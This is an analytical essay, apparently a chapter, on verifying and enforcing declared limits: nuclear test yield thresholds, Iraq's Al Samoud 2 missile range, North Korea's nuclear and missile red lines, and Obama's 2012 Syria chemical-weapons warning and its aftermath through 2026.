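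The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Police ignore a radar reading of 58.7, which corresponds to 160 kilotons, but would write a ticket at over 65, which corresponds to about 180 to 190. The comparison slightly overstates the accuracy of the instruments of the time. If yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, a test at exactly 150 kilotons would be measured at above 185 kilotons about 28 percent of the time. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, this falls to 6 percent, which is closer to the error rate drivers expect of radar.

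How much a high reading proves also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that out of 1,000 tests, 900 are at 150 kilotons and 100 are at 200. If the measurement uncertainty is a factor of two, about 187 of the legal tests and 50 of the illegal ones will read above 200, so only about one such reading in five comes from a real violation. If the uncertainty is a factor of 1.3, only about 14 legal tests will read that high, along with the same 50 illegal ones, so nearly four in five are real. A government deciding whether to enforce a limit should therefore weight the harm of a violation by the probability that it occurred, and also consider the damage from punishing someone who complied. Inspectors faced a similar question when they found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent in Iran, as do AI developers when they dispute what a capability test has measured.

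### Whether uncertainty is room to cheat

Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons could have been as large as 300. This was true but misleading. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less is one in 40. The chance of this happening with two such tests in a row is one in 1,600, and with three it is one in 64,000. An evader also risks an overestimate. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan suggested at a hearing that a 300-kiloton test might show up as 450, and Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, agreed that it could.

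The Pentagon could have made a better argument, that a Soviet test measured above 150 kilotons could escape a credible accusation if the excess was plausibly measurement error. If Washington made accusations only when the estimated yield exceeded 200 kilotons, a 300-kiloton test would escape 13 percent of the time and a 200-kiloton test half the time. The argument is weaker for repeated violations, because the chance that three 300-kiloton tests would all escape is only about 0.2 percent.

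Averaging the readings from many tests reduces only random errors. If twenty tests all have a yield of 150 kilotons and the errors are independent, the average of the readings, taken on the logarithmic scale, is good to within about 17 percent even when each reading is good only to a factor of two. An error in the geological correction does not average out, because it shifts every reading in the same direction. If it inflated every yield by a quarter, a test at 150 kilotons would read above 200 about 43 percent of the time instead of 21, and more tests would only make the false pattern look more convincing. An error in the other direction would hide cheating, but the Soviets could exploit it only if they knew the Americans were underestimating their yields.

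The remedy for this kind of error was calibration, and the treaty provided for some. After ratification, the two governments would exchange geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area. But the Senate was reluctant to ratify a treaty it could not verify, and without ratification the exchange that would have helped verify it did not take place until 1988. Sceptics could fairly object that the original treaty gave the United States no independent way to check the yields Moscow supplied.

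Van der Vink and Paine think the objection was largely a pretext. The Reagan administration opposed a complete ban on nuclear testing, and doubts about this treaty kept a stricter one off the agenda. One of the two worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned for a complete ban, so their reading of motives calls for some caution. But they have useful evidence. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained the finding of likely violation by saying that the United States could not verify compliance "beyond reasonable doubt", which treats a failure to prove compliance as evidence of a violation. The standard had also become stricter. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates, reasoning that a sustained programme of large tests would be detected and that a single hidden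 test would gain Moscow little.

### The joint experiments and ratification

Reagan wanted to measure yields with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable as it spreads, and its speed gives the yield. American officials claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that seismic methods would do about as well once the Soviet site had been calibrated, and would not need foreigners at every test. If engineers using CORRTEX misjudged the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre, their estimate for a test near 150 kilotons would be off by about 50 kilotons.

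In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. At the American test, in Nevada, the CORRTEX method gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent violation of the 150-kiloton limit. The American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said that the yield was "clearly below" the threshold, giving the American test the benefit of the doubt that Washington had denied to Soviet tests. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton test will measure above 150 about 30 percent of the time, so the CORRTEX reading was unremarkable.

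In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new protocols that let each side inspect the site of any test by the other above 35 kilotons. For tests above 50 kilotons, each side could also take its own shock-wave measurements, and seismic measurements from inside the testing country. These lower thresholds made cheating much harder, because an evader had to disguise a large test as one near 35 kilotons instead of one near 150. In February 1990 the Bush administration had already softened the US finding from a "likely" violation to a statement that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

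The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) gives the most careful verdict on the old dispute over Soviet compliance. The committee ruled out major violations and found the record consistent either with full compliance or with "a few slight violations", though it doubted the Soviets had any military reason for them. It acknowledged that even under the new protocols the Soviets could slightly exceed the limit without the United States being certain. The Senate consented unanimously to ratification later that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with bringing about ratification in December. They surely helped, but relations with Moscow had also improved greatly by then.

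### Iraq's Al Samoud 2

Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2 missile between 1998 and 2002, when no UN inspectors were in the country. In its weapons declaration of December 2002, it admitted that the missile had flown beyond 150 kilometres in 13 of 23 flight tests, though never by more than 33 kilometres. A US government account, *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*, also reports 13 flights over the limit, but out of 40 tests.

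Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council in January 2003 that the missile had exceeded the limit by about 20 percent. According to Fox News' *U.N. Inspectors Watch Test Fire of Missile Engine*, he wanted further study before calling this a violation, because Iraqi officials had told him the final version would stay under 150 kilometres. His doubt was reasonable, since a missile's range depends on its fuel and warhead weight, and a prototype can therefore fly further than the finished weapon.

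Blix convened missile experts from seven countries in New York on 11 and 12 February. His later letter to the Iraqi government, which the American commentator Rich Galen reproduced on his website, describes simulations based on Iraq's own data. The panel did not try to judge individual flights, but concluded unanimously that two variants of the Al Samoud 2 missile could exceed 150 kilometres. Blix therefore ruled that the resolutions prohibited the Al Samoud 2 and told Iraq to hand over all the missiles and associated equipment for destruction. Because the ruling concerned what the design could do, Iraq could not keep the missiles by promising to fly them shorter distances.

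Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, called this "unacceptable" and said that the missiles were "practically within the range we are allowed to have", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Big test for pride of Iraqi arsenal* (2003). He had a point that the excess was small. The Washington Institute, a think tank, noted that a missile with a range just under 150 kilometres could already hit targets throughout Kuwait and into Jordan and Turkey if Iraq moved it close enough to the border. It thought the 183 kilometres reached in testing would make the missile easier to protect, which is a fairly modest gain.

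Iraq nevertheless gave in. It destroyed four missiles on 1 March, in time for the UN deadline, and Blix called this "a very significant piece of real disarmament" (DW, *Iraq Complies with U.N. by Destroying Missiles*, 2003). A few days later, inspectors supervised the destruction of three more missiles, a launcher, five engines and a casting chamber, according to their joint statement published by the IAEA (2003), the UN's nuclear agency. Dawn's *Baghdad destroys more missiles* reported that Iraq had destroyed 68 of about 120 missiles by 16 March.

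Washington and Moscow could have argued for years over a reading of 183 kilotons, 22 percent above the test limit. In the missile case, Iraq itself supplied the distances, and inspectors could examine the missiles and watch bulldozers crush them. The limit had also applied to Iraq since 1991, and the panel's unanimous finding was hard to dismiss as American propaganda because its members included Russian and Chinese experts. Destroying the missiles ended the violation, whereas an illegal nuclear test cannot be undone, and Blix could demand their destruction in a letter, without a new sanctions vote or an air strike.

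The threat behind the letter was also unusually believable. StrategyPage's *Iraq* (2003) reports some 150,000 American troops in the Persian Gulf by 13 February. They were not there because the missiles exceeded the limit by 33 kilometres, but their presence made refusal far too dangerous to justify keeping the missiles. All these conditions were present at once, so the case cannot show which mattered most. The limit alone had not been enough, since Iraq had exceeded it while the inspectors were away.

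The Security Council's limit prevailed, but this did not protect Iraq. The United States' demands went beyond the missiles, and Saddam Hussein had little reason to think that giving them up would prevent an attack. The invasion began on 20 March, when Iraq still had dozens of the missiles left to destroy.

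## North Korea: nuclear tests and missile ranges that passed declared limits

Saddam Hussein gave up missiles when an American army was on his border. North Korea's leaders were never as vulnerable, because their artillery can reach Seoul. Between 1994 and 2022 they passed declared limits on spent nuclear fuel, nuclear tests and long-range missiles. The United States and its allies responded mostly with sanctions, and after most crossings they shifted their main objection to a later stage of the programme.

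### The fuel rods at Yongbyon, 1994 and 2003

The spent fuel from North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon contained plutonium that reprocessing could extract for bombs. In November 1993 President Bill Clinton said that North Korea "cannot be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb". Outsiders could not see a bomb being developed, but they could watch the fuel, so Washington warned Pyongyang not to unload the reactor without IAEA inspectors present. According to the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*, North Korea unloaded it anyway, in a way that hid how it had run the reactor, and the United States broke off talks.

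Until then North Korea had been careful. The Heritage Foundation's *Defusing North Korea's Nuclear Threat* complained that the country had defied inspectors for months without formally breaking the "continuity of NPT safeguards", which would have risked UN sanctions.

Ashton Carter, a Pentagon official during the crisis, described the American response in his 2003 Senate testimony, *Three Crises with North Korea*. Defense Secretary William Perry ordered a plan to bomb Yongbyon with conventional weapons. The planners were confident that the strike would bury the plutonium and set the programme back by years, but thought it might well start a war in the crowded suburbs of Seoul. According to papers published by the National Security Archive, South Korea's defence minister told Perry that in another war "the country will be totally wiped out".

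Former president Jimmy Carter then visited Pyongyang and returned with an offer to negotiate. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze Yongbyon under inspection in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bomb material. This amounted to a limit of zero new plutonium, stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members extract plutonium if they account for it. The freeze lasted eight years. Ashton Carter estimated that without it North Korea could have had about fifty bombs' worth of plutonium by 2003.

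But the limit left out missiles and did not let inspectors search the country for hidden uranium plants. In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme, and the oil shipments stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty.

American warnings were much milder this time. PBS NewsHour's *Background Nuclear Response* reports that Secretary of State Colin Powell had called the restart at Yongbyon grave but "not a crisis". An official text in the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Efforts to Stop the Spread of Weapons of Mass Destruction* described reprocessing as "a serious escalatory step in the wrong direction". Officials kept "all options" open, but Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2003* records President George W. Bush saying on 6 January that "we have no intention of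 invading North Korea". Bush had given the assurance that accompanies a red line but very little of the threat, so North Korea could expect to avoid invasion whether or not it reprocessed.

An American official told The Washington Times (2003) that the government had decided "not to draw red lines" because the North Koreans habitually said "let's push up to that red line, let's cross that red line". VOA's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat* (2003) reported that in October 2003 North Korea again announced that it had reprocessed some 8,000 fuel rods and was using the material for weapons. Powell called this a matter of "the most serious concern". Bush offered a written security guarantee, and the consortium building the two promised reactors suspended work.

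### From having a weapon to selling one

By May 2003 the Bush administration was already preparing to accept a North Korean bomb. Dawn's *US to focus on halting export*, relaying The New York Times, quoted an official as saying that Bush's main worry was "not what they've got, but where it goes". The official said Washington probably could not find out how much North Korea was producing. A limit on sales was hardly easier to verify, since a few kilograms of plutonium are much easier to hide than a reactor.

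Bush publicly kept the older limit. *Can Trump Enforce His Red Line on North Korea?* (Acton, 2017) quotes Bush's 2005 warning that "a nuclear-armed North Korea will not be tolerated". On 29 June 2006 Bush called a planned long-range missile launch "unacceptable". North Korea launched the missile on 4 July and tested a nuclear device in October. The Security Council condemned the launch, and after the nuclear test it banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and luxury goods. Bush responded to the test by setting a new limit, saying that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" for transferring nuclear weapons or material.

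The nuclear test was conspicuous enough to end any argument about whether North Korea had crossed a line, but it did not make a military response any less dangerous. Four months later, Washington agreed to a new deal that gave North Korea oil in exchange for shutting down Yongbyon again.

North Korea's compliance with the limit on transfers also soon came into question. In April 2008 American officials disclosed that North Korea had helped Syria build a reactor, which Israel had bombed the previous September. Much of that help came before Bush's warning, and a reactor is neither a weapon nor bomb material, so it was arguable whether North Korea had crossed the line. Washington continued the talks and took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism that October.

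### "It won't happen"

In his New Year's address for 2017, Kim Jong Un said that North Korea was in the "final stage of preparation" for testing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), usually defined as one with a range above 5,500 kilometres. President-elect Donald Trump replied on Twitter that North Korea claimed to be close to having a nuclear weapon "capable of reaching parts of the U.S.", and added, "It won't happen!" Acton noted that, read literally, the tweet ruled out a capability, not the test Kim had announced.

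North Korea may already have been able to hit American territory with a nuclear missile in 2015. Jackson (2018), in *Entry 49*, a journal he kept while writing a book on North Korea, found at least four occasions that year when senior defence officials said publicly that it could. The Obama White House played these statements down. It had treated the firing of an ICBM from a mobile launcher as the unacceptable step.

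North Korea tested ICBMs on 4 and 28 July 2017. In August the Security Council banned its exports of coal, iron and seafood, and Trump threatened "fire and fury". On 17 August the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, gave the most precise definition of the limit so far. *Moon's N. Korean red line remark causes stir* (Kim, 2017) quotes him as saying that North Korea would cross a red line if it "completes development" of an ICBM and "weaponizes it by fitting a nuclear warhead on it", and that the country was "nearing the threshold".

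Asia Times translated the first condition differently, as North Korea launching an ICBM "again", so the next test would have met one of the two conditions. The Diplomat's *North Korea Has Already Crossed Moon Jae-in's Red Line* (2017) argued that Moon was too late, since American intelligence had concluded that North Korea could already fit compact warheads to its missiles. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Faint red lines* reported that some South Korean liberals worried the definition would leave Seoul with fewer options once North Korea met it.

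Moon also did not say what the punishment would be for crossing the line. On the same day, he ruled out war and claimed an effective veto over American military action (The Jakarta Post, *There will be no war on Korean peninsula*, 2017). North Korea could therefore assume he would oppose the most serious penalty available.

North Korea tested its most powerful nuclear device on 3 September and a larger ICBM on 29 November. The Security Council capped North Korea's oil imports and banned its textile exports. After the November launch, Moon told Trump that North Korea had still not proved that its warhead could survive re-entry into the atmosphere. By then the limit had moved from testing to range and then to a working warhead.

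### Why range is a poor limit

A missile fired from North Korea on a normal path towards America would fly over or near Japan. North Korea therefore fires most of its long-range missiles almost straight up, and they land in the sea a thousand kilometres or so away. Analysts infer from the peak height how far each missile could have gone on a flatter path. Ignoring the air, the Earth's rotation and the distance covered while the engines burn, the greatest range is roughly

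range = 2R × arcsin(h/R)

where h is the peak height and R the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres.

| Launch | Peak height, by North Korea's account | Range from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2017 | 2,802 km | 5,800 km |
| 28 July 2017 | 3,725 km | 8,000 km |
| 29 November 2017 | 4,475 km | 9,900 km |
| 24 March 2022 | 6,248 km | 17,500 km |

The formula tends to underestimate range, because a steep climb wastes more thrust against gravity. Published estimates for the second launch were around 10,000 kilometres. Anchorage is about 5,900 kilometres from the 4 July launch site, so whether the missile launched that day could reach "parts of the U.S." depended on assumptions that nobody could check. Russia told the Security Council that it was a medium-range missile and objected to a statement calling it intercontinental.

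Payload matters at least as much. A rocket stage adds speed

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass before the fuel burns and m₁ the mass after. Imagine an upper stage with 7 tonnes of fuel, 1 tonne of structure and an exhaust speed of 2.7 kilometres per second. Raising its payload from 300 to 600 kilograms costs about 0.46 kilometres per second. If the missile could fly 8,000 kilometres with the lighter payload, it would manage only about 6,250 with the heavier one, which is enough for Anchorage but not for Seattle. Observers on the ground do not know what a test missile carries. South Korea's defence ministry concluded that the record flight of March 2022 was an older missile than North Korea claimed, probably with a reduced payload.

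Whether a warhead would survive re-entry is even harder to judge from outside. A warhead on a steep test flight spends less time in the heat of the atmosphere than one on a normal path, so the test does not reproduce the conditions of an attack. Experts still disagreed in 2026 about whether North Korea had solved the problem, according to CBS News' *North Korea tests missile that it claims can target U.S. mainland*. Jackson complained that North Korea could not strictly prove it could hit America until it did so.

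North Korea and the United States disagreed even about what counted as a long-range missile test. On 29 February 2012 North Korea agreed to stop such tests in return for food aid, and sixteen days later it announced a satellite launch. Washington considered this a disguised ICBM test, because satellite rockets use much of the same technology, and the deal collapsed.

### The return to testing and the limits of 2026

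In April 2018 Kim suspended nuclear and ICBM tests, and he met Trump that June. Their second summit failed in February 2019. The Security Council had already set the most explicit limit of the dispute in a December 2017 resolution, which stated that if North Korea tested another ICBM or nuclear device, the Council "will take action" to restrict its petroleum supplies further.

North Korea resumed ICBM tests in early 2022. In May the United States proposed the tighter oil cap. Thirteen of the fifteen Security Council members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it. The earlier resolution had named both the act and the penalty, but imposing the penalty still required a new vote. In 2024 Russia also vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions.

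In his clearest threat, President Joe Biden said in April 2023 that a North Korean nuclear attack would "result in the end of whatever regime" carried it out. By then, American limits had shifted from North Korea's nuclear capability to its possession of nuclear weapons, and then to their use.

South Korea's current president, Lee Jae Myung, relies more on offers. Observador's *Seul diz que Pyongyang está na "fase final" de possuir míssil nuclear* (2025) reported that he judged North Korea to be in the last phase of building a nuclear-armed ICBM but apparently not finished. Eight years earlier, Moon had also said that North Korea was near this point. Reliability improves gradually, so the programme can keep advancing indefinitely without reaching a limit set at "completion".

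In September 2026 Lee told AP that he wanted North Korea to stop expanding its arsenal, then reduce it, then dismantle it, with concessions at each stage. The Korea Herald editorial *Freeze not enough* (2026) objected to his offer of sanctions relief in exchange for a freeze. AP reported that Trump put the arsenal at 57 warheads and that other estimates were above 100. According to Antena 3's *Pericolul este global*, Lee had warned in January that North Korea was making enough material for 10 to 20 weapons a year and would send its surplus abroad, as Bush had feared in 2003.

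On 3 October North Korea fired another ballistic missile, and Seoul held an emergency security meeting (Yi, 2026, *No clear path ahead for Lee's 'pacemaker' role amid Trump pressure*). In November Kim called for more nuclear weapons, days after ignoring Trump's offer to meet (PBS News, 2026, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*).

### Why sanctions and not force

The penalties on North Korea grew with its violations, contrary to the common claim that it crossed these lines without any response. After the 2017 sanctions, its recorded exports fell by more than 80 percent in a year, and Kim's main demand at the 2019 summit was sanctions relief. But North Korea regards its weapons as the only guarantee that its government will survive, so it was willing to accept severe economic losses for them.

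The threat of force might have been large enough, but using force risked the destruction of Seoul. That danger was about as great in 1994, when Washington seriously prepared to strike, as in 2003, when it did not. The more important change was that a strike could achieve less. In 1994 the fuel rods were in one known place, but by February 2003 North Korea was moving them where, in Ashton Carter's words, they could "neither be inspected nor entombed by an airstrike". The Christian Science Monitor's *Rising risks of nuclear N. Korea* also cited the war in Iraq, poor intelligence and the opposition of South Korea's new president as obstacles to a strike.

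China limited the alternatives to force. It voted for every round of UN sanctions from 2006 to 2017 but never cut off North Korea's oil. An oil cutoff was probably the only economic penalty that could have threatened the government's survival.

Others blame American vagueness. "Unacceptable" and "will not be tolerated" name no punishment, and the hawkish analyst Henry Sokolski, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Waiting Game Called Risky*, argued that unenforced nonproliferation rules are meaningless. He was right that North Korea learned from the warnings to expect little punishment. But American officials were vague largely because they did not want to fight, and clearer wording would probably not have helped much. North Korea ignored two specific warnings, the one in 1994 about unloading fuel and the Security Council's threat in 2017.

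The 1994 freeze held longer than any other limit. It was precise and inspected, and it rewarded North Korea for complying. Hecker, in *Lessons Learned from the North Korean Nuclear Crises*, written after the first tests, doubted that any incentive would still be enough. 38 North's *Bad History* (2017) blames both sides for the collapse of the earlier deals, because Washington did little to keep its promise to improve relations and Pyongyang went back on denuclearization. If that is right, Washington's failure to keep its assurance did as much damage as the weakness of its threat.

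## Syria: the 2012 warning on chemical weapons and what followed

President Obama was reluctant to fight in Syria, where an uprising against President Bashar al-Assad had become a civil war. On 20 August 2012 he made a threat about chemical weapons there that was as vague as most of the American warnings to North Korea. Chemical weapons ought to be easier to draw a line around than uranium or missiles. Schelling used poison gas as an example of a salient limit, arguing that two armies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it. Obama's wording was closer to "some gas", which Schelling said raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances.

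### What Obama said

A reporter asked Obama whether he might use the American military in Syria, if only to keep the chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, Obama said his red line was that "we start seeing a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He added, "That would change my calculus."

Obama's red line against "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons being moved or used set no clear threshold, and a few shells of sarin, a nerve agent, might not have crossed it. Moments later he warned of "enormous consequences" for movement or use without mentioning quantity, so the same answer contained a loose limit and a strict one. The ban on movement was even odder, because an army may move chemical weapons to protect them. Syria did so within weeks, according to Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, and Washington did not treat it as a violation. By April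 2013, U.S. officials had narrowed the ban on movement to transfers to terrorist groups.

Obama's warning was vaguer about the penalty than about the limit. He said that crossing the limit would change his calculus, which committed him only to reconsidering his policy. Listeners still heard a hint of force. Horsley (2012), reporting for the American radio network NPR, said the next morning that Obama had so far resisted using the military in Syria but had warned that this could change.

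Obama also gave Assad a rather weak assurance. In the same answer he repeated that Assad "needs to step down" and described how the United States was helping the opposition plan a transition. Assad therefore had less to gain by holding back, though he could still hope to avoid American bombing.

### Small attacks and the demand for proof

Reports of small chemical attacks came from Homs in December 2012 and from Aleppo and Damascus in March 2013. On 25 April 2013 the Obama administration told senators that its intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that Syria had used sarin on a small scale. In the White House's *Background Conference Call by White House Official on Syria*, an unnamed official explained why this did not yet prove that Syria had crossed the line. The evidence included samples from people's bodies, but the chain of custody was unclear, so the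 agencies could not confirm how those people had been exposed. The official also recalled America's history with intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, presumably meaning the false claims made before the invasion of Iraq, and wanted an "airtight" case.

The official said any chemical attack had "very likely" originated with Assad's government because it controlled the stocks. But the official described the red line as applying "when we firmly establish that there has been chemical weapons use". On that wording, Syria could not cross the line until Washington had finished investigating. Syria could slow the investigation by keeping UN inspectors out, and it did keep them out.

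A reporter on the call passed on a warning from Senator Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, that without action now Syria would see no penalty for limited use. Her argument concerned V, the value of preventing later violations. The official replied that Washington was watching closely and that any further use would take place under that scrutiny, but scrutiny is a weak penalty.

The next day Obama himself again suggested that the amount of use mattered. The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With King Abdullah II of Jordan* (2013) records him saying that the world could not permit "the systematic use" of chemical weapons on civilians. When reporters pressed him about the red line, he said "this is not an on-or-off switch". He added that a government killing tens of thousands of innocent people had in many ways crossed a line already. That is a reasonable moral view, but it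 made chemical weapons look like one more item on a scale of atrocities. On 30 April, according to AFP's *Obama wants more certainty on Syrian chemical arms* (2013), he said that proof would make him "rethink" his reluctance to use force, which was as near as he had come to naming a punishment.

On 13 June 2013, Rhodes announced in *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Strategic Communications Ben Rhodes* that US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that Assad's forces had used sarin and other chemical weapons several times in the past year. Laboratories had found sarin in samples from a number of people, though the results could not show who had released it. The agencies also had reports of Syrian officials planning chemical attacks. They estimated that such attacks had killed 100 to 150 people, and said the count was probably incomplete.

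Rhodes then said that chemical weapons had changed the president's calculus and that the United States would expand its aid to the Supreme Military Council, the rebels' main command. The statement does not mention arms. Global Issues' *Obama to Increase "Scope and Scale" of Aid to Syrian Rebels* (2013) described the new aid as "presumably lethal" and reported that the administration was still arguing over what to send. Officials told other reporters to expect small arms and ammunition, and the first of these reached the rebels only in September. Global Issues also reported that Rhodes had cited the growing role of Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, so Washington might have increased its aid even if Syria had never used sarin.

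By the administration's own figures, chemical weapons had caused 100 to 150 of the war's 90,000 deaths. The deaths from each attack were too few, on their own, to justify entering the war. The administration could justify a stronger response only by treating any use of the weapons as a breach of the ban itself, and Obama had made that argument less clear in April.

### Ghouta, Parliament and Congress

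On 21 August 2013, a year and a day after Obama's remark, rockets carrying sarin hit the rebel-held Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Obama first called it "a big event of grave concern" (The White House, 2013). On 30 August, he said the attack had killed "well over 1,000 people, including hundreds of children" (GovInfo, 2013).

The American assessment put the death toll at 1,429. British intelligence said at least 350, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières reported 355 deaths in three hospitals it supported. The two lower figures are minimums, since many victims never reached a hospital. Washington did not publish enough detail for outsiders to check its total. Assad's government blamed the rebels. UN inspectors confirmed that sarin was used, but their mandate did not let them say who had fired it.

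By the US government's count, the Ghouta attack killed roughly ten times as many people as all the earlier attacks it had detected. This seemed to bear out Feinstein's warning, and the mild response in June may well have encouraged the attack. But the American assessment also described the army as frustrated by its failure to clear those suburbs, and that frustration could have led it to use sarin anyway.

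Obama prepared to strike, and Britain and France meant to join him. On 29 August the House of Commons rejected the British government's motion by 285 votes to 272, although the motion only supported action in principle and promised another vote before British forces took part. Memories of the Iraq war strongly influenced the debate. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval, which American presidents had often not sought before using limited force.

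This gave part of the decision to people who had made no threat. A Senate committee approved the strike by 10 votes to 7, but the House of Representatives seemed likely to refuse. On 4 September Obama told reporters in Stockholm, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line." The June statement had already described red lines that had existed "within the international community for decades". The ban on chemical weapons was older than Obama's threat, but the threat to punish this particular government was his. Sharing responsibility for the line was a way of reducing A, the penalty he would face for backing down.

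### The deal of September 2013

On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry promised the strike would be an "unbelievably small, limited kind of effort". Asked whether Assad could avoid it, he said Assad could surrender all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to. Russia took up the suggestion the same day, and Syria accepted it. On 14 September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the treaty.

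Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Ships had carried them all out of the country by late June 2014, and several states then destroyed them. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared.

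AP (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* both report that Assad joined the treaty to avert air strikes, and the latter also mentions Russian pressure. This is a little surprising, since the threat was weaker in September than at the end of August. However, Assad could not be sure that Congress would refuse, or that Obama would comply if it did. Obama had also offered no clear assurance in 2012, but now Assad knew what to hand over, to whom and by when, and that doing so would cancel the strike.

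The deal had two gaps. Inspectors started from Syria's own declaration, so they could verify that Syria had given up what it declared, but this did not show that it had declared everything. The penalty was also uncertain, because the Security Council had resolved to impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again but would still have to vote on them. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions, much as they later blocked the promised oil cap on North Korea.

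### Chlorine, then sarin again

Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, used to purify water, and the treaty forbids it only as a weapon, so Syria could legally keep stocks of it. From April 2014, while ships were still removing the declared agents, helicopters dropped chlorine on villages in northern Syria. OPCW investigators confirmed the use of chlorine that year, and a joint UN-OPCW panel later blamed the Syrian air force for several of the attacks. The disarmament deal was incomplete in the sense defined earlier, because Assad could go on gassing people without the materials he had surrendered.

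The responses to the main attacks were as follows. The death counts are approximate.

| Attack | Agent | Deaths | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks to June 2013 | Mainly sarin | 100–150 | More aid to rebels |
| Ghouta, August 2013 | Sarin | 350 to over 1,400 | Threat of strikes, then disarmament deal |
| Northern villages, 2014–15 | Chlorine | A few in each | Security Council condemnation |
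| Ltamenah, March 2017 | Sarin and chlorine | A few | None at the time |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | Sarin | Over 80 | 59 American missiles fired at one air base |
| Douma, April 2018 | Chlorine | 43 | American, British and French strikes on three sites |

Governments responded to the number of people killed and paid little attention to which chemical was used. They launched strikes after the chlorine attack at Douma but not after the sarin attack at Ltamenah. Investigators did not formally blame the Syrian air force for Ltamenah until 2020, so Washington may not have known enough to act in 2017. But in June 2017 the White House explicitly tied its warning to the scale of killing, saying Assad would pay "a heavy price" for "another mass murder attack" with chemical weapons. Smaller chlorine attacks continued in early 2018 without any strike.

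The OPCW moved far more slowly. In July 2020 its executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and all its remaining weapons, and Syria declared none of them. In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's voting rights and other privileges. This penalty was mild and easy to carry out, but it was not enough to make Assad comply.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

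Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. In May 2026, 19 of the 26 questions that the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014 were still open. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspected more than 100 others.

That month inspectors reached several undeclared sites and found dozens of bombs and rockets. The National (2026) reported more than 70 of them, as well as raw ingredients for sarin, and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces had used in their sarin. Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reported that the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun and the rockets of the type used at Ghouta. cash.ch's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt* placed the finds around Hama, Homs and Latakia, where Assad's support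 had been strong. These finds make Assad's claim that rebels carried out the Ghouta attack even harder to believe.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Security Council the discovery disproved Assad's claim to have had no active programme after 2014. Leftover bombs are clearer evidence of concealment than of continued production. The sarin attacks of 2017 are better evidence that some of the programme remained operational.

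In June 2026 Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, a nerve-agent ingredient and empty munitions to its declaration. According to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a machine transcript of a Security Council meeting that September, the OPCW restored Syria's rights in July. In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under its supervision since 2014. Russia's representative complained at the meeting that OPCW staff had spent ten years politicising the Syrian file and dragging it out, but the hidden weapons suggest that the staff were right to keep it open.

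The search for Syria's chemical weapons is unfinished. Inspectors found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could account for them.

### Failure or disarmament

Critics see the episode as a failure that began before Ghouta. They argue that Obama set a limit, let Syria pass it in small steps, and then accepted a bargain that left Assad in power and in practice made him Washington's partner in removing the weapons. Assad went on using chlorine, kept part of his arsenal and returned to sarin within four years. Critics also argue that the retreat damaged American credibility elsewhere and lost Obama support at home, which is a separate dispute (see "Whether backing down costs a state its credibility or a leader public support").

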